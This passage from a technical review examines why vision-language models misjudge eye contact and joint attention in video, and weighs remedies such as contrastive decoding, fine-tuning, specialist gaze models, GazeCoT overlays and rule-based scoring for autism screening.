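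The worked examples may also teach a model to judge eye contact by head direction. The analysis in the positive example concludes that a child and a woman are looking at each other because their heads and faces are turned towards each other. In the negative example, two soldiers have their heads bent over their equipment. Neither analysis describes anyone's eyes, so a model that copied the method would report eye contact whenever two heads faced each other. A better pair of examples would show the same two people facing each other, once with eye contact and once with one of them looking down.

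Another approach is to make the model describe the video before it reasons. *VKnowU* (2025) gives examples in which Video-R1, a model trained to reason about video, starts with the answer options instead of the footage and reaches the wrong conclusion. The paper's own model, VideoKnow+, first describes what it sees and does better in these examples, but it was also trained differently. In EyeVLM, the prompt that began with a description of the scene recovered less than half of the loss in eye-contact F1.

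Reasoning does not always hurt. ChatGPT-5.4-Thinking, a model built to reason, had the highest eye-contact score of the untrained VLMs in EyeVLM.

### Comparing two versions of the video

Contrastive decoding changes how a model chooses each word. A language model gives every candidate word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In contrastive decoding, the model also scores the words using a version of the input that lacks some of the evidence. If a word scores just as well without that evidence, its score is probably based on something else, such as what usually happens in similar scenes.

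In *EventHallusion*, Zhang and colleagues apply this to video by removing frames. One of their models receives 32 frames of the original and eight of the altered version. The eight frames still show the people, the objects and the setting, but much less of the movement. The adjusted score of each word is

z = (1 + α) × z(original) − α × z(altered),

where α sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose a clip shows a woman repairing a bicycle, and the model has to choose between "riding" and "repairing". The scores below are invented, and α is 0.5.

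| | "riding" | "repairing" | More likely word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original video | 2.0 | 1.8 | "riding" (55%) |
| Altered video | 2.4 | 1.0 | "riding" (80%) |
| Adjusted score | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.8 | 1.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.2 | "repairing" (60%) |

With fewer frames, the model is more likely to choose "riding", so the correction lowers that word's score relative to "repairing". To avoid implausible words, the method also discards any word whose adjusted score is below a set fraction of the highest original score.

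The correction changes the answer only if the altered video favours the wrong word much more strongly than the original does. Let g be the wrong word's lead over the right one. The adjusted lead is

(1 + α) × g(original) − α × g(altered),

which is negative only if g(altered) is more than (1 + α)/α times g(original), or three times when α is 0.5. In the example, it is seven times as large.

This is a problem for eye contact. If a father and daughter face each other throughout a clip while she looks at her plate, both the eight-frame and 32-frame versions show their heads facing each other. The model then favours "yes" about equally in both, so the correction barely changes its answer.

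Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three older models. The table shows the number of correct yes-or-no answers without and with the method, calculated from the published percentages.

| Videos | Questions | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | VideoChat2 | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday event | 102 | 73 → 76 | 23 → 26 | 85 → 86 |
| Unusual throughout | 114 | 56 → 58 | 19 → 20 | 61 → 58 |
| Partly unusual | 193 | 136 → 142 | 92 → 96 | 113 → 128 |
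| All | 409 | 265 → 276 | 134 → 142 | 259 → 272 |

On videos that are unusual throughout, the method gained two of the models three correct answers between them and lost the third model three. The method should help most with these videos, where the scene suggests an event that does not happen.

The correct answer is always "no" for the first two kinds of video, so a model could also improve on them by answering "no" more often. This explanation does not fit VILA well, because it did worse on one of them. Most of its gain came from the partly unusual videos, where some questions ask whether anything unexpected happened and the correct answer can be "yes". The published results do not count correct "yes" and "no" answers separately, so they cannot show whether answering "no" more often explains the gains.

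The amount of added computation depends on the number of extra frames. LLaVA-NeXT-Video had to process 40 frames instead of 32, and VILA 20 instead of 12. The method also needs the model's internal scores, which users of closed models often cannot get.

### Testing contrastive decoding on other data

Zhang and colleagues explored the method's settings on the same benchmark that they used to measure its gains, so a test on other videos, such as *CCTVBench* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), is more informative. *CCTVBench* pairs 305 real videos of traffic accidents with generated versions in which the accident does not happen. It has 1,776 pairs of yes-or-no questions. In each pair, the correct answer to one question is yes for the accident video only, and the correct answer to the other is no for both videos. A model passes only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos. Random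 answers would pass about 6% of the time.

| Altered version used for the contrast | Passed, Qwen3-VL-2B | Passed, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| Fewer frames | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Frames with added noise | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| The other video in the pair | 9.9% | 18.6% |

Removing frames helped the larger model slightly and did not help the smaller one. Using a paired video of the same scene without the event worked best, but such a video is not available in ordinary use.

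Before any correction, Qwen3-VL-8B tended to answer "no". It answered "no" to both questions for 76% of the accident-free videos, but it answered "yes" to the true question and "no" to the false one for only 28% of the accident videos. A remedy that made it answer "no" more often would be the wrong one here. Zhou and colleagues do not report whether the gains came from fewer false reports or fewer misses.

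Research on still pictures gives a stronger reason for doubt. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) examined contrastive decoding on POPE, a test that asks whether an object is in a photograph. Half the questions name an object that is there, so recall and the false positive rate follow from the accuracy and the share of yes answers. With a for accuracy and p for the share of yes answers,

recall = a + p − 0.5 and false positive rate = p − a + 0.5.

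The table shows this applied to the version that adds noise to the picture. The absent objects in the second set are harder to reject because they often occur with objects that are in the picture.

| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | Answers yes | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random absent objects | Ordinary | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76% | 2% |
| | Contrastive | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85% | 8% |
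| Likely absent objects | Ordinary | 80.9% | 54.0% | 85% | 23% |
| | Contrastive | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91% | 35% |

The method was meant to reduce hallucinations, but in both sets it made the model answer yes more often and increased the false positive rate. Accuracy rose where the model had answered yes too rarely and fell where it had answered yes too often. If the method had the same effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, which already reports too much eye contact, it would produce more false reports.

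Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, studied how contrastive decoding works inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. Simple classifiers could tell from the model's internal numbers whether the object in question was present, but the contrastive correction made almost no use of that information. When the model wrongly answered yes, the correction based on a noisy copy of the picture pushed the answer further towards yes 96.5% of the time. The researchers then replaced the correction with one constant for every question. The best constant gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for ordinary decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tested, which had mostly shifted the threshold for answering yes.

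In free descriptions, Bendre and colleagues found that contrastive methods helped mostly because they also exclude unlikely words. This brings them closer to greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely word, and greedy decoding alone did better than any of the methods. This objection does not apply to *EventHallusion*, which used greedy decoding throughout. Bendre and colleagues also did not test video or the removal of frames, so the temporal version could still work differently. Testing it against a constant would show whether it does more than move the threshold.

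Newer methods mostly change what the model compares. *SEASON* (2025) adjusts how strongly each word is corrected, based on whether the word seems to reflect an error about time or about the content of a frame. *MACD* (2026) uses the model's own feedback to choose which objects and frames to hide, because random changes can miss the cue that caused the error. *VADER* (2026) keeps the same formula but increases attention to the video in one version and reliance on expectation in the other. *SPOD* (2026) drops the contrast and uses the differences between frames in a single pass.

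For eye contact, the natural way to alter the video is to blur everyone's eyes and leave the rest unchanged. The difference between the model's scores for the original and blurred videos would measure how much the eyes contribute to the answer. If the model ignores the eyes, however, the difference would be close to zero, and contrastive decoding, which amplifies this difference, would have little effect.

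### Spreading attention to neighbouring frames

A model can also recognise two events but report a false connection between them, such as describing an unrelated smile as a response to a wave. Joint attention depends on connections between events.

*VERHallu* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models on 574 clips from the *Mr. Bean* television series and films, in which events often defy expectation. The 7,676 questions cover what caused an event, what happened next and which smaller event took place during a larger one. Some questions are about an event that does not occur in the clip, and the model should answer that it cannot tell.

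Key-Frame Propagating needs no training. It finds the frames that receive the most attention in the model's middle layers and strengthens the frames around them. A frame at distance d from a key frame gets the weight exp(−d²/2), so the nearest neighbours get 61% of the key frame's weight and the next ones 14%. The idea is that models often find the event named in the question but miss what happens just before and after it.

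| Percentage correct | Event absent | Cause | Order | Smaller event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.6 | 40.8 | 50.5 | 40.7 |
| with contrastive decoding (noise) | 48.5 | 41.9 | 49.5 | 38.3 |
| with Key-Frame Propagating | 44.6 | 41.9 | 49.1 | 45.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 2.7 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| with Key-Frame Propagating | 9.1 | 15.3 | 19.3 | 15.1 |

The method helped Qwen2.5-VL with smaller events but made it worse at recognising that an event was absent. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues explain that when the event never happens, no frame should get extra attention, so the method strengthens irrelevant frames. Applying it in later layers avoided the harm but also removed the gain. Qwen2.5-VL's overall score per video rose from 27.8 to 43.5, which is hard to reconcile with changes of six points or less in every component.

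LLaVA-NeXT improved most at classifying whether one event was part of another, from 16.7% to 55.8%. Two thirds of the event pairs had no such relation, so always answering "none" would have scored 67%. The improvement may therefore come largely from answering "none" more often. The researchers chose the method's settings using questions from the same benchmark and did not test the method on other videos.

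### Training on balanced examples

The largest improvement in recognising eye contact comes from training. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on questions such as "Is there eye contact between the two people?", with equal numbers of yes and no answers. They varied the wording so that the model would not depend on one phrase. They used LoRA, which adds a small set of adjustable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

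One version was trained first to locate gaze in photographs and then on the collection used for the test. Another was trained jointly on gaze location and social gaze, using all the collections. The table gives F1 for eye contact in single frames.

| Model | VideoAttentionTarget | ChildPlay |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 0.794 | 0.769 |
| Trained in two stages | 0.929 | 0.887 |
| Trained jointly | 0.894 | 0.905 |
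| MTGS (specialist) | 0.895 | 0.862 |

The trained model cannot have reached 0.929 just by answering "no" more often. On a balanced test, that score requires a recall of at least 87% and a false positive rate of at most 15%, down from 41%. If the two kinds of error are equally common, the false positive rate is about 7%. The 0.905 on ChildPlay requires a recall of at least 83% and a false positive rate of at most 21%. The difference between 0.887 and 0.905 may be due to chance, because the ChildPlay test has only 213 distinct cases of eye contact and the researchers trained each version once.

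The visual encoder did not change during training, so its output must already have contained much of the information needed to recognise eye contact, which the original model did not fully use. That information may be mostly about head direction. Wang and colleagues limited each picture to about 200,000 pixels, which leaves very little detail in the eyes of anyone far from the camera. If heads usually face each other in the positive examples and not in the negative ones, training would also reward the model for relying on head direction. Clips in which two people's heads face each other but one person's eyes look away would show whether the model learned to use anything more.

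Half the pairs in both the training and test data make eye contact. If the error rates stayed the same in footage where only one pair in ten does, at least 42% of the trained model's reports of eye contact would be correct, or about 60% if false positives and false negatives are equally common in the test. The figure for the original model would be 20%. MTGS was trained on many more pairs without eye contact, which may help it on such footage.

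The test frames come from the same collections as the training frames, and no results show how well the trained model recognises eye contact elsewhere. There is better evidence that training to locate gaze carries over to another collection. A version trained only on photographs had an average error of 0.130 of the picture's dimensions on VideoAttentionTarget, down from 0.249 before training and about the same as the version that had also trained on that collection (0.133). More training data also reduced the error in gaze direction on the photographs themselves, from 25.4 degrees after 1,000 examples to 16.0 after 50,000 and 14.5 with the full set.

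### Training attention on human gaze

Training can also influence which parts of a picture a model attends to. Pani and Yang (2025), in *Gaze-VLM*, used video from head-mounted cameras with eye trackers, which recorded where the wearer was looking. They trained models to describe what the wearer was doing or would do next, and penalised attention that differed from the wearer's gaze:

total loss = text loss + λ × Σ A log(A / H).

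Here A is the share of the model's attention on each patch of the picture, H is the share of the wearer's gaze on it, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. The sum runs over all patches and frames. Suppose a picture has two patches, a cup that gets 90% of the wearer's gaze and a table that gets 10%. If the model divides its attention equally between them, the sum is 0.51. The sum is zero when the model's attention matches the gaze. The trained model needs no eye tracker, but one version took 2.3 seconds per description instead of 1.7.

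To measure hallucinations, Pani and Yang had people rate descriptions of 200 examples from models with and without this training, unlabeled and in random order. The raters found clearly invented or unrelated content in 41 descriptions (20.5%) from the ordinary model and 28 (14%) from the trained one. If the two sets of descriptions were independent, the margin of error would be about plus or minus seven points, so the 6.5-point difference could be chance. A paired comparison would be more precise because both models described the same examples, but Pani and Yang do not report the numbers needed for one.

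The raters did not count omissions, so the trained models may have invented less by reporting less. That is less likely because their descriptions were also closer in meaning to the reference texts, although GPT-4V had written those texts. A model with the same added components but no gaze penalty did not improve, so the gain probably came from the gaze data. The trained models' descriptions were also closer to the references on a second collection of first-person videos, but Pani and Yang did not count hallucinations there.

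This study uses the gaze of the person wearing the camera, so the training does not teach a model to judge where other people are looking. Researchers could adapt the study's penalty to eye contact by rewarding attention to both people's eyes. That might keep the model from overlooking the eyes, but the model would still need labelled examples to learn which way they point.

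## Giving the model measured gaze and checkable evidence

A developer can also leave the VLM unchanged and measure gaze with a separate model. The VLM then reasons about the measurements instead of judging gaze from the picture. In a related approach, the VLM records timed events, and fixed rules determine the conclusion. Both approaches make errors easier to trace, but neither helps much if the measurement or the record is wrong.

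### From a head to a gaze point

A specialist gaze model takes as input a picture and a box around one person's head. Many designs use two networks, one for the cropped head and one for the whole scene, and combine their outputs. Gaze-LLE uses only one, a general-purpose vision network whose weights stay fixed during training. This network encodes the whole picture, and a small decoder combines the result with the position of the head.

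The output is a heatmap, a grid of scores for how likely the person is to be looking at each part of the picture. The highest score marks the gaze point. Software can test for eye contact by finding both people's gaze points and checking whether each falls inside the other person's head box. Suppose the model detects a real look with probability r and reports a look that didn't happen with probability f, and its errors about the two people are independent.

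| What the two people do | Chance that the rule reports eye contact | With r = 90% and f = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Look at each other | r² | 81% |
| Only one looks at the other | r × f | 9% |
| Neither looks at the other | f² | 1% |

Requiring two separate looks keeps false reports rare but misses more real eye contact. On single video frames, Qwen3-VL-8B misses little real eye contact but reports a lot that isn't there.

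A model with a good average score can still place the gaze point on the wrong thing. Ye and colleagues trained an improved version, GazeLLE-v3, whose gaze points were on average 0.093 of the picture's dimensions from those that annotators had marked, compared with 0.096 for people. The average distance to the nearest annotator's point was 0.038. In a full-HD frame, a horizontal error of that size is 73 pixels, enough to move a gaze point from the centre of a head 100 pixels wide to outside it.

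### A camera in the partner's glasses

Detecting eye contact is much easier when the camera sits between the eyes of the person being looked at. In *Detection of eye contact with deep neural networks* (Chong, Clark-Whitney and colleagues, 2020), an adult wore glasses with a small camera in the bridge while playing or talking with a child. A child who looks the adult in the eyes also looks almost straight into the camera, so the network only has to recognise a look at the camera.

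The researchers trained the network on 4.3 million labelled frames of 103 people, 57 of them with autism. Training it first to estimate head pose and gaze direction in three dimensions raised its F1 for eye contact from 0.916 to 0.940. The researchers counted a frame as eye contact only if the network's output probability was above 0.9, then smoothed the results over time to reduce errors from blinks, blur and failed face detection.

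| 18 test sessions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| Average of ten trained coders | 91.8% | 94.6% |

Each coder's score comes from a comparison with the consensus of the other nine. The network agreed with individual coders as well as the coders agreed with each other (kappa of 0.891 and 0.888, respectively). Chong and colleagues also used the network's labels to repeat the analyses of two earlier studies of eye contact in autism, and reached the same conclusions. If eye contact filled a tenth of the frames, the network's precision and recall would imply a false positive rate below 1%.

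The network detects only whether the child is looking at the adult. The camera shows that the adult's head faces the child, but not where the adult is looking, so a child who looks up while the adult glances down at notes would count as making eye contact. The method also does not work on existing home videos. Chong and colleagues note that with a camera elsewhere in the room, a system would need to estimate head pose and gaze angle in three dimensions to work out where the child is looking.

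### Two cameras on the wall

Kosmydel and colleagues mounted their cameras on the walls instead, one aimed at the infant and one at the caregiver. Their system passes the two views through identical copies of Gaze-LLE without the final step that produces heatmaps. A small transformer combines the features from both views and outputs the probability of mutual gaze. A second model does the same for joint attention, which here means only shared attention.

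| | F1, system | F1, Llama-4 | False positive rate, system | False positive rate, Llama-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual gaze | 0.825 | 0.480 | 30% | 17% |
| Joint attention | 0.767 | 0.610 | 19% | 45% |

The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming exactly balanced test sets. The system found more real cases of joint attention than Llama-4 and reported fewer false ones, but it did not do both for mutual gaze.

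The features from Gaze-LLE probably account for much of the system's success. A simpler network trained on the same recordings without them was right about mutual gaze only 53% of the time, though it also differed in other ways. Sampling one frame per second, the system would process an hour of video in about six minutes, while Llama-4 would take about seven hours on twice as many graphics processors.

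The study has only 13 infant-caregiver pairs, each recorded seven times, and the test set comes from two recordings. Other recordings of the same families may have been in the training data, so the system could do worse with new families. The system also gives only a probability for each moment, so a researcher cannot check its reasoning as easily as a gaze point.

### What specialists and VLMs each do better

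Huynh and colleagues compared specialist gaze models with VLMs on the public part of NEST. One question is whether two people are looking at each other, at the same object or neither. Another is what they are both looking at. SemGaze is a specialist gaze model that also names the object a person is looking at.

| Model | Parameters | Each other, same object or neither | What they are looking at |
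|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 93.2% | 88.7% |
| Gaze-LLE | 0.3 billion | 64.7% | – |
| SemGaze | 0.2 billion | 62.7% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 62.0% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | not published | 62.0% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 56.0% | 85.4% |

Gaze-LLE's 2.7-point lead on the first question is small. With about 900 questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly three points, so the best VLMs may be just as good. More importantly, Gaze-LLE did at least as well with about a hundredth of Qwen3.5-27B's parameters, and all the models scored far below people.

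Another gaze model selected most of NEST's clips. This could have helped the specialists by leaving out real eye contact that gaze models tend to miss, but it could also have hurt them by including moments that such models mistake for eye contact.

The VLMs did far better on the second question. Part of their score does not depend on gaze, since Qwen3.5-27B got 48% right without the video. But they are also much better at recognising objects, so it makes sense to have a specialist estimate where someone is looking and a VLM describe what is there. Huynh and colleagues recommend such a combination, with people reviewing the hardest social exchanges.

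### Drawing gaze on the picture

GazeCoT, developed by Ye and colleagues, combines the two in this way:

1. A face detector finds each person's face.
2. GazeLLE-v3 produces a heatmap for each person.
3. Software draws a box around the person's head, a line from the head to the gaze point and a dot at the end. Each person gets a separate copy of the picture, so that the lines do not overlap.
4. Software crops the area around the gaze point, and a small VLM describes the crop in a sentence.
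5. The main VLM receives the original picture, the marked copies and the descriptions, all clearly labelled, and answers the question.

Ye and colleagues tested GazeCoT on the controlled photographs from Zhang and colleagues' study of head and gaze direction. GPT-4.1 named the right object 44% of the time on its own and 68% with GazeCoT. On a new set of 320 questions about social situations, such as what a girl is about to pick up, GazeCoT raised scores by about 10 points. GPT-4.1 Mini with GazeCoT did better than GPT-5 without it.

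The full process took 11 seconds per photograph, compared with 5.2 seconds for GPT-4.1 alone. Skipping the written descriptions cut the time to 5.9 seconds and slightly improved GPT-4.1's accuracy on these simple photographs, but the descriptions helped on the social questions.

For video, the researchers used 11 recordings of parents and children playing, each 20 to 60 seconds long. GPT-4.1 wrote notes on each recording twice, once with the gaze marks and descriptions and once without them. Both times it worked from one frame per second and a transcript of the speech. Ten graduate students in early childhood education watched the recordings and rated the notes from 1 to 7 without being told which system had produced them.

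| Average rating | With GazeCoT | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5.38 | 4.03 |
| Comprehensiveness | 5.24 | 4.45 |
| Usefulness | 5.20 | 4.29 |
| Explainability | 5.45 | 4.73 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.24 | 4.26 |

One rater said the GazeCoT notes had much less made-up content, and another said the ordinary notes sometimes included invented shifts in joint attention. These are impressions, since nobody counted the false statements. The raters may also have guessed which notes used gaze data, because those notes mention gaze so often.

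The VLM can still add claims of its own when it is given measured gaze. In the published example, the notes for seconds 19 to 22 describe parent and child as focused on the toys "and each other". The lines about what each person was doing in those seconds mention toys and a laptop, but not either person looking at the other.

### How a gaze error reaches the answer

Suppose a father looks at his daughter's plate while she looks at him, but the gaze model places his gaze point on her face. The software draws a line from his head to her face, and the small VLM describes the crop as a girl's face. The main VLM then has a line and a sentence that both indicate he is looking at her. Their agreement is not independent evidence, because both come from the same wrong heatmap. Since the daughter's gaze point is correctly on her father, the main VLM reports eye contact.

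The main VLM also receives the original picture, so it could in principle correct the mistake, but GazeCoT's results suggest that it seldom does. When Ye and colleagues replaced GazeLLE-v3 with the older Gaze-LLE and changed nothing else, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the controlled photographs fell from 68% to 54%. With GazeLLE-v3, all four VLMs tested, from GPT-4.1 Mini to GPT-5, scored nearly 70%. A stronger VLM therefore did little to correct wrong gaze points, as might be expected of models that judge gaze barely better than chance on their own.

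GazeLLE-v3 still makes mistakes about head and eye direction. In one example, it also failed to account for a cup blocking a person's view as they drank. The face detector, which runs earlier, works poorly for people turned away from the camera, and if it misses someone, the VLM gets no gaze data for that person.

### Scoring a written record with fixed rules

*A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) makes the evidence checkable without measuring gaze separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro watches a home video and writes a table of events. Each row gives a start and end time, the behaviour, the sign of autism it may indicate, any relevant context and whether the observation is "certain" or "possible". Gemini also logs typical behaviour, such as clear eye contact.

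The VLM may log a lack of joint attention or a lack of response only if an adult first tried to engage the child, for example by pointing or calling the child's name, because otherwise the child had nothing to respond to. The VLM must also record in the row how the adult tried. It can log avoidant eye contact whenever it seems to occur, even if no adult tried to engage the child.

In the next step, a language model receives the table and the child's age but not the video. It can mark behaviours that are common at that age as less certain, and it can add a row if the whole table shows the child taking little interest in other people, but it cannot delete anything.

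Fixed rules then compute the score. The weight of each sign is

w = ln[sensitivity / (1 − specificity)],

where sensitivity is the share of children with autism who show the sign and specificity is the share of other children who do not. Li and colleagues estimated these values mostly from published research. For avoidant eye contact they used 85% and 80%, which gives a weight of ln(0.85 / 0.20) = 1.447. Each sign counts only once, with its full weight if certain and a quarter of it if possible. The social signs together can contribute at most 1.5, while repetitive behaviours have no limit. A total of 1.5 or more flags the child.

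A single error about eye contact can change the result. Suppose a child clearly avoids eye contact and possibly ignores an adult's pointing, which has a weight of 1.576.

| What the VLM logs | Calculation | Total | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | 1.447 + 0.25 × 1.576 = 1.841, limited to 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Typical eye contact instead of avoidance | 0.25 × 1.576 | 0.394 | No |

The arithmetic is right in both cases, but the second total is wrong because the VLM reported eye contact that did not happen. As in Shi and Choo's two-step method, only a person who checks that row against the video can find the mistake.

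The researchers tested the method on videos of 43 children, 12 with autism and 31 without, and ran each version three times. The table gives averages per run, calculated from the published percentages.

| Version | Children with autism found (of 12) | Others wrongly flagged (of 31) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM decides directly | 10.3 | 11.7 | 69.0% |
| VLM writes a table, language model decides | 5.0 | 2.7 | 77.5% |
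| Same, with stricter rules for logging | 5.7 | 1.7 | 81.4% |
| Same, but fixed rules decide | 7.7 | 1.7 | 86.0% |

Compared with the VLM's direct decisions, the full method wrongly flagged ten fewer children but missed between two and three more with autism. Much of this difference comes from the choice of threshold. Li and colleagues found that a lower threshold would give the full method about the same error rates as the VLM's direct decisions.

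The comparison between the last two rows is better evidence for fixed rules, because both versions used the same tables. The rules found two more children with autism without flagging more of the other children. Part of that gain may come from choosing the cut-off on an earlier run with the same children. When the researchers left out the child being scored while choosing the cut-off, the rules found about seven of the 12.

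Even with fixed rules, the results vary between runs because the VLM writes a somewhat different table each time. The full method changed its answer between runs for 19% of the children, compared with 16% when the VLM decided directly. But it was right in all three runs for 32 children instead of 26. The three children with autism whom it missed in every run had nearly empty tables, and no scoring rule can recover events that the VLM did not log.

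### When to abstain or ask a person

A system should answer "unclear" when the video does not show enough to judge gaze, for example when someone's eyes are hidden or too small. Kosmydel and colleagues' system leaves out frames in which it cannot confidently detect both faces. Users need to know how many moments a system leaves out, because omissions can distort the results. Suppose eye contact occurs in 100 of 1,000 moments, and the system leaves out 300 moments without eye contact because someone has turned away. The measured rate of eye contact then rises from 10% to about 14%, even if the system judges every remaining moment correctly.

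For the other cases, the decision to ask a person depends on how likely eye contact is and what each error costs. Let p be the probability of eye contact, F the cost of a false report, M the cost of a miss and R the cost of having a person check. Reporting eye contact costs (1 − p)F on average, and not reporting it costs pM. If a person's check settles the matter, it is worthwhile when it costs less than either, which means

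R / M < p < 1 − R / F.

If a false report and a miss each carry a penalty of 10 and a check carries a penalty of 2, a person should review cases where the probability that the event occurred is between 20% and 80%. If the penalty for a false report is 20, the upper limit rises to 90%.

This works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the cases given a probability of 80% are real. Researchers should check this on footage where eye contact is as common as in actual use. A person should also review cases where the VLM and the gaze model disagree, or where removing one row of the evidence table would change the result.

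Where eye contact is rare, a person can review only the frames in which the system reports it. If mutual gaze occurred in 10% of frames and Kosmydel and colleagues' system kept its error rates, the system would report it in about 36% of frames and be right in a quarter of those. Reviewing those frames would remove most of the false reports and spare the person nearly two thirds of the footage, but the system would still miss about 8% of real mutual gaze. Reviewers should judge each moment before they see the system's answer, since a line drawn from one face to another could make them think the two people are looking at each other.
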